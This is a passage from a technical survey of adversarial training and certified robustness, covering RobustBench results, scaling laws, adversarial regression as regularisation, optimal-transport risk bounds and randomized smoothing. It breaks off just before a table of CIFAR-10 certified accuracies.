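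Two early variants tried to avoid most of the computation that adversarial training requires. "Free" adversarial training (Ali Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation, and repeats each batch several times. "Fast" training (Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, 2020) computes each perturbation with a single sign step from a random start. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 41.47% for the free version and 43.21% for the fast version, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues, and the fast version used a smaller network.

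One-step training can collapse suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and three runs for each. The last column gives standard accuracy for models trained at radius 8/255, and the other columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | No attack (8/255) |
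|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 74.72% | 61.58% | 0.00% | 84.89% |
| Sign step, random start | 71.47% | 54.85% | 35.77% | 80.14% |
| Sign step, stronger noise | 73.14% | 59.81% | 41.65% | 74.73% |
| Step based on an ℓp norm, no noise | 76.14% | 62.12% | 42.43% | 79.81% |

The plain sign step works at the two smaller radii and fails completely at 8/255, although that model has the best standard accuracy of the four. A full sign step tests only one corner of the ball, so the network can learn to classify that corner correctly while its loss surface curves so sharply that other points in the ball have a high loss. Robustness measured with the one-step attack used in training then looks excellent. Running a multi-step attack on held-out images every epoch detects this failure and adds little computation.

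A random start delays the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In the same comparison, that method also fell to 0.00% at a larger radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100, noisy one-step training roughly matched ten-step training at three radii, then dropped to 0.00% at the fourth and largest. A regulariser designed to prevent the collapse reached 3.46% there, but even ten-step training reached only 4.13%, so none of these classifiers is of much use at that radius.

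### Robust overfitting and when to stop

Multi-step training has its own, slower problem, which is overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They avoided the decline by stopping training at the peak. Long training usually harms ordinary deep networks much less.

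RobustBench lists the network of Rice and colleagues at 85.34% standard and 53.42% robust accuracy. TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%, and the baseline of Mądry and colleagues is more than nine points behind both in robust accuracy. The stopping time may therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of a better objective. This comparison is rough because Rice and colleagues used a network twice as wide as the other two.

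The stopping rule needs its own data, since choosing the best epoch on the test set biases the accuracy estimate upwards. According to Wu and colleagues, a common recipe is to set aside 1,024 training images and keep the epoch with the best accuracy on them under a 40-step attack. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but too large to rank neighbouring epochs. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images and used the last epoch instead of stopping early.

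### Smooth activations and generated images

The standard activation function, max(0, v), has a derivative that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. As an attack moves the input, units switch on and off and the gradient jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss at the next. SiLU, which is vσ(v), has nearly the same shape without the corner. It also satisfies the smoothness condition in Danskin's theorem. Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU in all their models. The leaderboard doesn't isolate SiLU's contribution, because the leading entries also differ in size and data.

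The effect of added data is much easier to see. The usual source is a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into images, fitted to the training set. Three leaderboard entries use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16:

| Year | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

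The 2023 entry did better with half as many images, drawn from a better generator. The training recipe also changed, so the images may not explain all of the gain. Wu and colleagues held the recipe fixed and varied the share of generated images. Their transformer's standard accuracy rose from 77.16% with CIFAR-10 images alone to 94.40% with 90% generated images, and its accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.85% to 73.77%. This is an extreme case, because transformers overfit small datasets badly.

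Generated images help even though a generator fitted to 50,000 images has no other observations of the population. Sampling from it is like a smoothed bootstrap. The samples fill the gaps between the training points according to the generator's assumptions about what images look like, and the classifier has to be stable there as well. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on generated images alone reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data.

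### The best current scores

A network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of 2 April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a modified Swin-L, a large vision transformer, as the most robust model for ImageNet at radius 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the unmodified Swin-L and for a convolutional network of the same size.

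| Dataset and radius | Model | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same with MeanSparse | about 365 million | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | similar to WideResNet-70-16, 267 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | about 197 million | 78.80% | 62.12% |
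| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |

The figure of 365 million is extrapolated from the sizes of two shallower networks of the same width. The leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images, and ViT-L/2 used 50 million. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 leaderboard models used no additional data.

MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of each internal feature from its mean. This raised the CIFAR-10 leader's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operator also makes gradients unreliable, and an attack that replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass cut the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The MeanSparse version of the best 2023 network, a modified WideResNet, lost its advantage in the same way. Bunzel's figure for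 the ImageNet version comes from AutoAttack alone, so its first place on ImageNet deserves little weight. The last two rows of the table are based on 1,000 images, and their standard error of about 1.5 points is too large to settle the order either.

ViT-L/2 may well be the best CIFAR-10 model, but its developers reported the scores themselves, and it was not on the April leaderboard. Bunzel found no models newer than 2024 on the leaderboard.

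Bunzel also compared the accuracy of leaderboard models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. For ℓ∞ attacks, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons across all datasets use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture, but some of the ordinary models were trained with older recipes, so the true loss there may be higher.

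### What more computing power would buy

Between 2018 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71%. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted scaling laws, which are regressions of performance on training resources, and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading results exactly.

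Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the loss as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. For a fixed budget, the fit recommends increasing N and D at nearly the same rate. By this standard the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 was too large and had seen too few images. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters and the same training budget scored 71.59%.

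The constant E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. According to the fit, it corresponds to a robust accuracy near 90%, even with a perfect generator. Getting close to that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the group's best network took a little over 10²¹. The exact limit is unreliable because the curve is extrapolated nine orders of magnitude beyond the data.

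However, the group found separate evidence for a limit. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack succeeded against their best network and showed the attacked versions to three members of the team and to GPT-4. They judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. So the assumption that no change within the ball alters the correct label appears to fail for about 7% of the test set at 8/255. Without those images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small, with three human readers from the same team, and the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images may have added to their errors.

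A classifier that agrees with people inside the ball isn't guaranteed to agree with them elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues used a generator to make 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be half, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each answer. It is more informative that 17 other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

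Other scaling studies also support using larger models, at least in preference to more training data. Across 36 vision models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) associates a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% fall in attack success, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2% fall.

For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The required computation grew roughly as N to the power 0.6, where N is model size. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training but ten times as much original training, so the defence adds proportionally less computation as models grow. This holds only if the attack used in training is strong enough; with a weaker one, no model of any size reached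 the target.

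## Adversarial training as a statistical estimator

Adversarial training takes a sample and returns fitted parameters, so statisticians can study it as they study the lasso or maximum likelihood. They can ask what penalty it imposes, how its risk depends on the sample size and the number of coefficients, and whether its errors have a known limiting distribution. The answers are clearest for linear regression because the attacker's problem has an exact solution there.

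### The penalty in linear regression

Let r = y − w·x be the residual of one observation. As with the logistic margin, an ℓ∞ attack with radius ε can change w·x by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. The attacker does best to push the residual further from zero, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2 .$$

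For an ℓ2 attack, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁.

With the coefficients (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) from the logistic example and a response of 1.5, the prediction is 1.1, the residual is 0.4 and the squared loss is 0.16. An attacker with radius 0.1 changes the input to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), which lowers the prediction to 0.75, so the residual is also 0.75. The squared loss is then 0.75² ≈ 0.56, which matches the formula's value of (0.4 + 0.1 × 3.5)².

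Averaging over n observations and expanding the square gives the objective of adversarial training:

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2 .$$

The first term is least squares, and the second looks like a lasso penalty whose weight is 2ε times the mean absolute residual. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression, using ten predictors measured on 442 diabetes patients. As the radius varied, ℓ∞ training produced almost the same sequence of fits as the lasso, and ℓ2 training came close to ridge regression.

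In one case, adversarial training matches the lasso exactly. Suppose the predictors are centred, all responses are positive, and the coefficients w are small enough that no residual is negative. The mean absolute residual then equals the mean response whatever w is, so the penalty depends on w only through ‖w‖₁. Every adversarial training solution that meets these conditions is therefore also a lasso solution for some penalty weight.

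The two methods differ in how the fit changes with the tuning parameter. In a small example, two observations have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and responses 3 and 1. The lasso minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖w‖₁.

| Attack radius ε | Coefficients from adversarial training | Lasso weight λ with the same fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 0.49 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 0.51 | (1.92, 0) | 1.08 |
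| 0.60 | (1.15, 0) | 1.85 |
| 0.70 | (0.34, 0) | 2.66 |
| 0.75 | (0, 0) | 3 |

Below ε = 0.5, adversarial training fits both responses exactly and does not shrink the coefficients. At ε = 0.5 the fit jumps to (2, 0). The lasso passes through the fits between (3, 1) and (2, 0) one at a time as λ rises from 0 to 1, while for adversarial training all of these fits are tied at ε = 0.5. A plot of the coefficients against ‖w‖₁ does not show this difference.

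Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the exact fit is typical of models with more coefficients than observations. For every radius up to a computable threshold, adversarial training returns the smallest-norm coefficients that reproduce every response. The lasso and ridge regression reach such a fit only in the limit as their penalty approaches zero. Once the radius is large enough, the ℓ2 version of adversarial training sets all coefficients to exactly zero, which ridge regression never does.

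Adversarial training also makes the penalty easier to choose. To guarantee a small prediction error, the analyst must set the lasso weight in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, which is usually unknown. The adversarial penalty above contains the mean absolute residual, so it grows with the noise while ε stays the same. For bounded predictors, a radius of order √(log d / n) is enough for this guarantee, where d is the number of coefficients. The square-root lasso, which replaces the mean squared residual by its square root, has the same advantage. In an experiment on wheat genetics by Ribeiro and colleagues, adversarial training with a radius set from simulated noise predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

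A radius of this order shrinks as the sample grows, which suits an analyst who wants accurate predictions on unaltered inputs. Defending against an attack of fixed radius requires a training radius that does not shrink, although in the same experiments the best training radius was not always equal to the attacker's.

For nonlinear regression, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) recovers the closed form by letting the attacker perturb the kernel's feature vector φ(x) instead of x. The worst-case squared loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. This is an upper bound on the loss under any change to x that moves φ(x) by at most ε. For example, with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of Euclidean length up to about 0.07.

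Their algorithm fits a weighted kernel ridge regression repeatedly, using the previous fit to compute the weight 1 + ε‖f‖/|r_i| for observation i. Observations with small residuals get large weights, which helps explain why the method tends to fit some points exactly. With a default radius of order 1/√n, chosen without knowing the noise level, the method often did about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

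### A worst case over distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation fits parameters to the least favourable distribution within some distance of the data. Adversarial training is a special case, an observation that Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, credit to Staib and Jegelka (2017). It uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far each input may move, and holds labels fixed. The least favourable distribution within ε of the sample moves every training input to the position within ε where its loss is highest, and the expected loss under this distribution is the adversarial training objective.

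Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement, so an attacker can spend more on some observations than on others. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, the mean squared movement may be at most ε². In linear regression, moving input i by t_i in the ℓ∞ norm can raise its squared loss to (|r_i| + t_i‖w‖₁)². The attacker does best with t_i proportional to |r_i|, which gives

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\Big)^2 .$$

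The expression inside the bracket is the square-root lasso objective. The square-root lasso and adversarial training therefore defend against the same attacker with different budgets. With residuals of 1 and 3, ‖w‖₁ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the mean squared loss is 5 without an attack, 10 if the attacker may move each input by 0.5, and 10.5 if the attacker may divide the budget between the inputs, moving the first by 0.22 and the second by 0.67.

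### Risk when coefficients are as numerous as observations

Classical theory fixes the number of coefficients d and lets the sample size n grow. Proportional asymptotics let both grow with n/d held constant, which better matches large models. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) applies this approach to a linear model with independent standard normal predictors, normal noise and an ℓ2 attack.

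The risk of any fitted vector ŵ has an exact formula in this model. Let w* be the true coefficients and σ² the noise variance. The residual of a new observation is normal with variance s² = σ² + ‖ŵ − w*‖₂², so its mean absolute value is s√(2/π). Taking the expectation of the worst-case squared loss gives

$$s^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,s\,\lVert\hat w\rVert_2+\varepsilon^2\lVert\hat w\rVert_2^2 .$$

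The standard risk is s². With unlimited data, the solutions that best trade off the two risks are all w* shrunk toward zero. In the table, σ = 1, ‖w*‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Fitted coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| w* | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.52 w* (lowest adversarial risk) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under this attack, the true coefficients do worse than a rule that ignores the inputs. Classification with two equally common Gaussian classes has no trade-off between standard and adversarial risk, because rescaling the weights does not change the predicted label. In regression, the scale of the coefficients affects every prediction, so shrinking them raises the standard risk.

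Javanmard and colleagues derive the exact limits of the standard and adversarial risks for adversarial training with finite data. They use the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which reduces a large random optimisation problem to one over a few scalars. As n/d grows, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off. Compared with ordinary training, it lowers the standard risk when d exceeds n but raises it when n is much larger than d. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on images.

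The group also found double descent, in which the risk peaks near the interpolation threshold (the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible) and then falls again. The attack radius used in training moves this threshold, and in their linear model the risk is lowest at a size below it.

In 2024, Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard extended the analysis to random-features regression, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) summarises their result. Without an attack, the lowest risk occurs in models with more parameters than observations. As the attack strengthens, such models no longer attain the lowest adversarial risk, which Hassani and Javanmard call a curse of overparameterisation. The result assumes Gaussian data and concerns one estimator.

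A larger model can also be more robust. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, minimum-norm interpolating fits became more robust as predictors were added, provided the norm matched the attack. Their bound on the error added by an ℓ∞ attack grows with √d for a minimum ℓ2-norm fit, because a small ℓ2 norm still allows a large ℓ1 norm.

### The cost of fitting the noise exactly

Peng and Yang study how much accuracy any estimator loses by interpolating the training data. They consider a regression with d inputs spread over a cube, a smooth true function f and normal noise. They measure error as the largest squared difference between the estimate at the perturbed input and f at the original input. They require the estimate to be within a tolerance t of every training response, where t = 0 means an exact fit.

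Without an attack, an exact fit need not slow convergence. An analyst can take a good estimate and bend it sharply to meet each response, and the spikes cover almost none of the input space. An attacker can move a new input onto a spike. If the training points within reach have noise terms ξ_i, interpolation adds the average over x of

$$E\Big[\max_{i:\,\lVert X_i-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(\max\{|\xi_i|-t,\,0\}\big)^2\Big]$$

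to the order of the best achievable adversarial risk.

The size of this term depends on t:

- If t is at least a suitable constant times √(log n), the term does not slow convergence. The largest of n normal errors is of the same order, so such a tolerance lets the estimate ignore nearly all the noise and is interpolation in little more than name.
- If t lies between a constant and a smaller power of log n, and ε is at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n.
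- If t stays below a constant, the term is of order nε^d while that quantity is small. Once nε^d stays above a constant, the risk no longer converges to zero. If nε^d is larger than a multiple of log n, the term grows like log(nε^d), and always predicting zero eventually does better.

In this last regime, more data makes an interpolating estimate less robust. With one input uniform on [0, 1] and a radius of 0.01, a new input has about 20 training points within that radius when n = 1,000 and 200 when n = 10,000. The median absolute size of the largest noise term among them rises from 2.1σ to 2.9σ.

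Simulations show the same effects. The table gives median losses for the curve x³ − x on [−2, 2], with 80 training observations.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.91 of every response | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of every response | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel smoother (exact fit) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
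| Nearest neighbour (exact fit) | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network (exact fit) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimates differ only at the training inputs, so they are equally good without an attack. The singular-kernel smoother is nearly as good, but only without an attack. On another curve, at radius 0.1, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel smoother's loss from 1.233 to 2.246.

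Peng and Yang also trained a neural network in the ordinary way to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its test error on unperturbed data rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, though with a large standard error. Stopping at epoch 20 minimised the error under attack, while stopping at epoch 30 minimised the error on unperturbed data.

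Peng and Yang suggest that interpolation may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile, but their formula makes this doubtful for images. With 50,000 training images, 3,072 values per image and a radius of 0.031, nε^d is effectively zero, so a test image has essentially no training image within that radius. The theory also assumes that inputs are spread over the whole cube, which images are not. The mechanism is much more plausible for regressions with a few predictors.

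### The least achievable adversarial risk

Optimal transport gives the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach for a given data distribution. With two classes, an attacker can take an input from each class and move both to the point halfway between them, provided they are at most 2ε apart. A classifier must mislabel one of the two. The attacker therefore wants to pair off as much probability as possible, without using any input twice. Under the usual conditions, the least achievable risk is

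$$R^*=\max_{\pi}\ \pi\big(\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le 2\varepsilon\big),$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing some or all of the probability in class 1 with probability in class 2. This is an optimal partial transport problem, so called because some of the probability may remain unpaired.

Suppose six inputs on a line are equally likely. Class A is at 0, 1 and 2.8, class B is at 1.5, 1.9 and 6, and the radius is 0.5. The attacker can pair 1 with 1.5 and 2.8 with 1.9, but cannot form three pairs within distance 1 without reusing an input. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 2/6, or about 33%. A classifier achieves this risk if it predicts B from 1 to 2.4 and beyond 5, and A elsewhere.

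For the classes N(+1, 1) and N(−1, 1) at radius 0.5, shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other gives N(+0.5, 1) and N(−0.5, 1). The lowest possible error rate for distinguishing these is Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%. The rule sign(x) has this adversarial risk, so no rule can do better at this radius.

With more than two classes, the attacker can move inputs from three or more of them to the same point. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use such a case to show why the ε-ball makes statistical theory difficult. Three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ1 radius of 1. All three can reach (0, 0), so the lowest achievable risk is 2/3. If the third class moves outwards even slightly, it can no longer meet the others, and the risk drops to 1/3. A small sampling error can therefore cause a large error in the estimated risk.

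Kim and Kwon replace the ε-ball constraint with a penalty. Moving an input a distance D incurs a penalty of (D/ε)^q for some power q > 1, and the attacker maximises the error rate minus the average penalty. As q grows, the penalty approaches the ball constraint, which allows moves within ε without penalty and forbids longer ones. For finite q, the attacker never gains by moving an input further than ε, because the penalty would exceed 1 and the move can cause at most one error. The lowest achievable risk under the penalty is therefore never higher than under the ball constraint.

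The priced risk can be much lower than the risk for the ball. Merging two inputs at distance D has a total cost of 2(D/2ε)^q, and it raises the priced risk only if that cost is less than 1. In the six-point example with q = 2, the only pair worth merging is 1 and 1.5, at a cost of 0.5. The priced risk is then (1 − 0.5)/6 = 8.3%, compared with 33% for the ball.

### Two central limit theorems

Let R(P) be the priced risk of the best classifier for a distribution P, and let P_n be the empirical distribution of n labelled observations. An analyst can in principle compute R(P_n) by solving the transport problem on the sample. Kim and Kwon show how R(P_n) varies from sample to sample.

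Their first theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R(P_n)-E\,R(P_n)\big)\to N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}\,g(X,Y)\big).$$

The function g, called the optimal potential, solves the dual of the transport problem. One can read 1 − g(x, y) as the contribution of the observation (x, y) to the least achievable risk. To first order, R(P_n) fluctuates like an average of n independent contributions. Since g takes values between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the approximate standard error of R(P_n) is at most 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point for n = 10,000.

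The theorem requires the cost to be a strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than linearly, and to satisfy a technical condition on its shape. Powers q > 1 of Euclidean distance qualify, but powers of the ℓ∞ distance are not strictly convex, so the theorem does not cover the most common attack on images.

The second condition is that the optimal potential is unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes if each has a density with connected support and the attacker leaves some probability unpaired. With more than two classes, the analyst has to assume uniqueness.

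An extreme case shows why the unpaired probability matters. If an attacker could merge two equally common classes without penalty, the best classifier on a sample would always name the class that is more frequent in the sample. Its risk on the sample would be the share of the other class. The deviation of this risk from ½, multiplied by √n, converges to the non-normal limit −|Z|/2, where Z is standard normal.

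A more serious limitation is that the first theorem describes how far R(P_n) falls from its own mean, whereas an analyst wants to know R(P). The mean of R(P_n) is generally lower than R(P). This is because R(P) is a minimum of functions linear in P, which makes it concave, and Jensen's inequality then gives E R(P_n) ≤ R(P).

In high dimensions this bias can be almost as large as the risk. In the earlier model with 10,000 weak features, the class means are 6 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so an attacker with an ℓ2 ball of radius 3 can make the classes identical, and the least achievable risk is 50%. But two inputs from opposite classes are typically 141 apart, so in any sample of realistic size the attacker finds no pair close enough to make identical, and the computed risk is 0. Under the priced attack with the same radius, the computed risk is also 0, although the true value is positive. A confidence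 interval built from the first theorem would be narrow and would miss the true risk.

The second theorem removes the bias by changing the target. Let P^χ be the distribution of the data after adding independent noise with distribution χ to every input, and define P_n^χ in the same way from the sample. Then

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R(P_n^\chi)-R(P^\chi)\big)\to N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}\,g_\chi(X,Y)\big),$$

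where g_χ is the optimal potential for the noisy distribution, averaged over the noise. The averaging makes the potentials so smooth that standard empirical process theory applies to them.

The cost must satisfy the same conditions as before, and the potential must be unique for the noisy distribution. The inputs must not have heavy tails (bounded or subexponential inputs qualify), and their supports must have negligible boundaries. The noise must be symmetric, with a density that has more than d/2 integrable derivatives. Gaussian noise meets the last requirement in any dimension.

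An interval from the second theorem would cover the lowest achievable priced risk on noisy inputs. To bring that risk closer to the original target, the analyst would have to reduce the noise, but the theorem holds the noise distribution fixed as n grows and gives no rate at which the noise may shrink. It also doesn't specify how large n must be for the normal approximation to hold. The analyst would still have to estimate the variance from a fitted potential and approximate the noisy transport problem numerically.

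Neither theorem gives a routine confidence interval for a trained network. R(P) is the risk of the best measurable classifier, while a network comes from a restricted class and its training may stop far from the optimum. The theorems also use the 0-1 loss, whereas adversarial training minimises cross-entropy or a similar surrogate. Kim and Kwon leave neural-network classes and other losses to future work.

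There are bounds on the excess risk of a classifier that solves the penalised problem exactly on the sample. With d ≥ 3 inputs and n observations, the general bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many observations. This means 8 times as many for three inputs, and about 10^925 times as many for the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

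## Certifying predictions by random smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee for any single prediction, since a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. For a linear classifier, the distance from the input to the decision boundary gives this radius. Computing that distance is intractable for a large network, but smoothing the network gives a classifier for which the distance has a simple lower bound.

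### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let c be any classifier, u a standard normal vector and σ a noise level. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that c most often gives to noisy copies of x:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\ P\big(c(x+\sigma u)=k\big).$$

The NES attack averages a loss over the same Gaussian noise, but here the averaging helps the defender, because these class probabilities change slowly with x however irregular c is. In 2019 Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

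The proof treats the attack as a hypothesis test. Let p be the probability of the top class at x, and let A be the region where the classifier c predicts that class. An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts the distribution of the noisy copies from N(x, σ²I) to N(x + δ, σ²I). We know A has probability p under the first distribution and want the smallest probability it could have under the second.

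Call the first distribution the null hypothesis, the second the alternative, and A the acceptance region. The test has size 1 − p, and the probability of A under the alternative is its type II error. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio test has the smallest type II error of all tests of that size. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the likelihood ratio at a point z increases with δ·z, so the worst possible A is the half-space

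$$\{z:\ \delta\cdot(z-x)\le\sigma\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\}.$$

After the shift, this half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). The top class keeps its majority while this exceeds ½, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof assumes nothing about c, so it applies to networks of any size. If p is all we know about c, we can't certify a larger radius, because c might be the half-space classifier.

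In the three-coordinate logistic example, the margin is 1.1 and ‖w‖₂ is 2.29. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy keeps the original label with probability Φ(1.1/(2.29 × 0.5)) = 83%, and the formula gives a radius of 0.480. This is the exact distance to the boundary, and any other σ gives the same radius.

The certified radius can be far too small for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier outputs −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 elsewhere. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier outputs +1 at every input, so no attack can change its prediction. But at 0 the probability of +1 is 54%, so the certified radius is just 0.1.

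### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a network, so the analyst estimates it by simulation. Cohen and colleagues use four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and select the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the selected class appears.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound for its probability at error level 0.001.
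4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample is necessary because the winning class's count in the first sample tends to be above its expected value. If the first sample selects the wrong class, the second will usually lead to an abstention.

Suppose all 100,000 draws agree. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which this would happen with probability 0.001, so it equals 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. No input can get a larger radius from this many draws, even if the classifier gives the same label everywhere. The limit rises slowly with the number of draws, from 1.50σ for 100 draws to 3.20σ for 10,000, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

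Now suppose 99,000 draws agree and σ = 0.25. The lower bound is 0.9890 and the radius is 0.57. Ignoring sampling error and using the observed share of 0.99 would give 0.58, so at this sample size the confidence bound reduces the radius by only about 0.01.

The error level applies to each input separately. Over 10,000 test inputs, we can expect up to ten lower bounds to exceed the true probability, so up to ten certificates may be false. A Bonferroni correction sets the level at one in ten million per input, which makes all the certificates valid together with 99.9% confidence. It reduces the radius in the second example only from 0.573 to 0.567, and the limit for unanimous draws only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

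Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues also correct this share for false certificates. If 61% of 10,000 inputs pass, then with 99.9% confidence the smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 60.8% of them.

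Prediction with the smoothed classifier also requires simulation, but far less than certification does. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 draws, and 110 seconds to compute a certificate. The prediction rule abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot change the majority class but can bring the top two classes so close that the rule often abstains.

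### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the limit on the radius but obscures more of the image. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9, or 24 times the radius of 0.57. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained a new network for each σ on images with that level of noise. The table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

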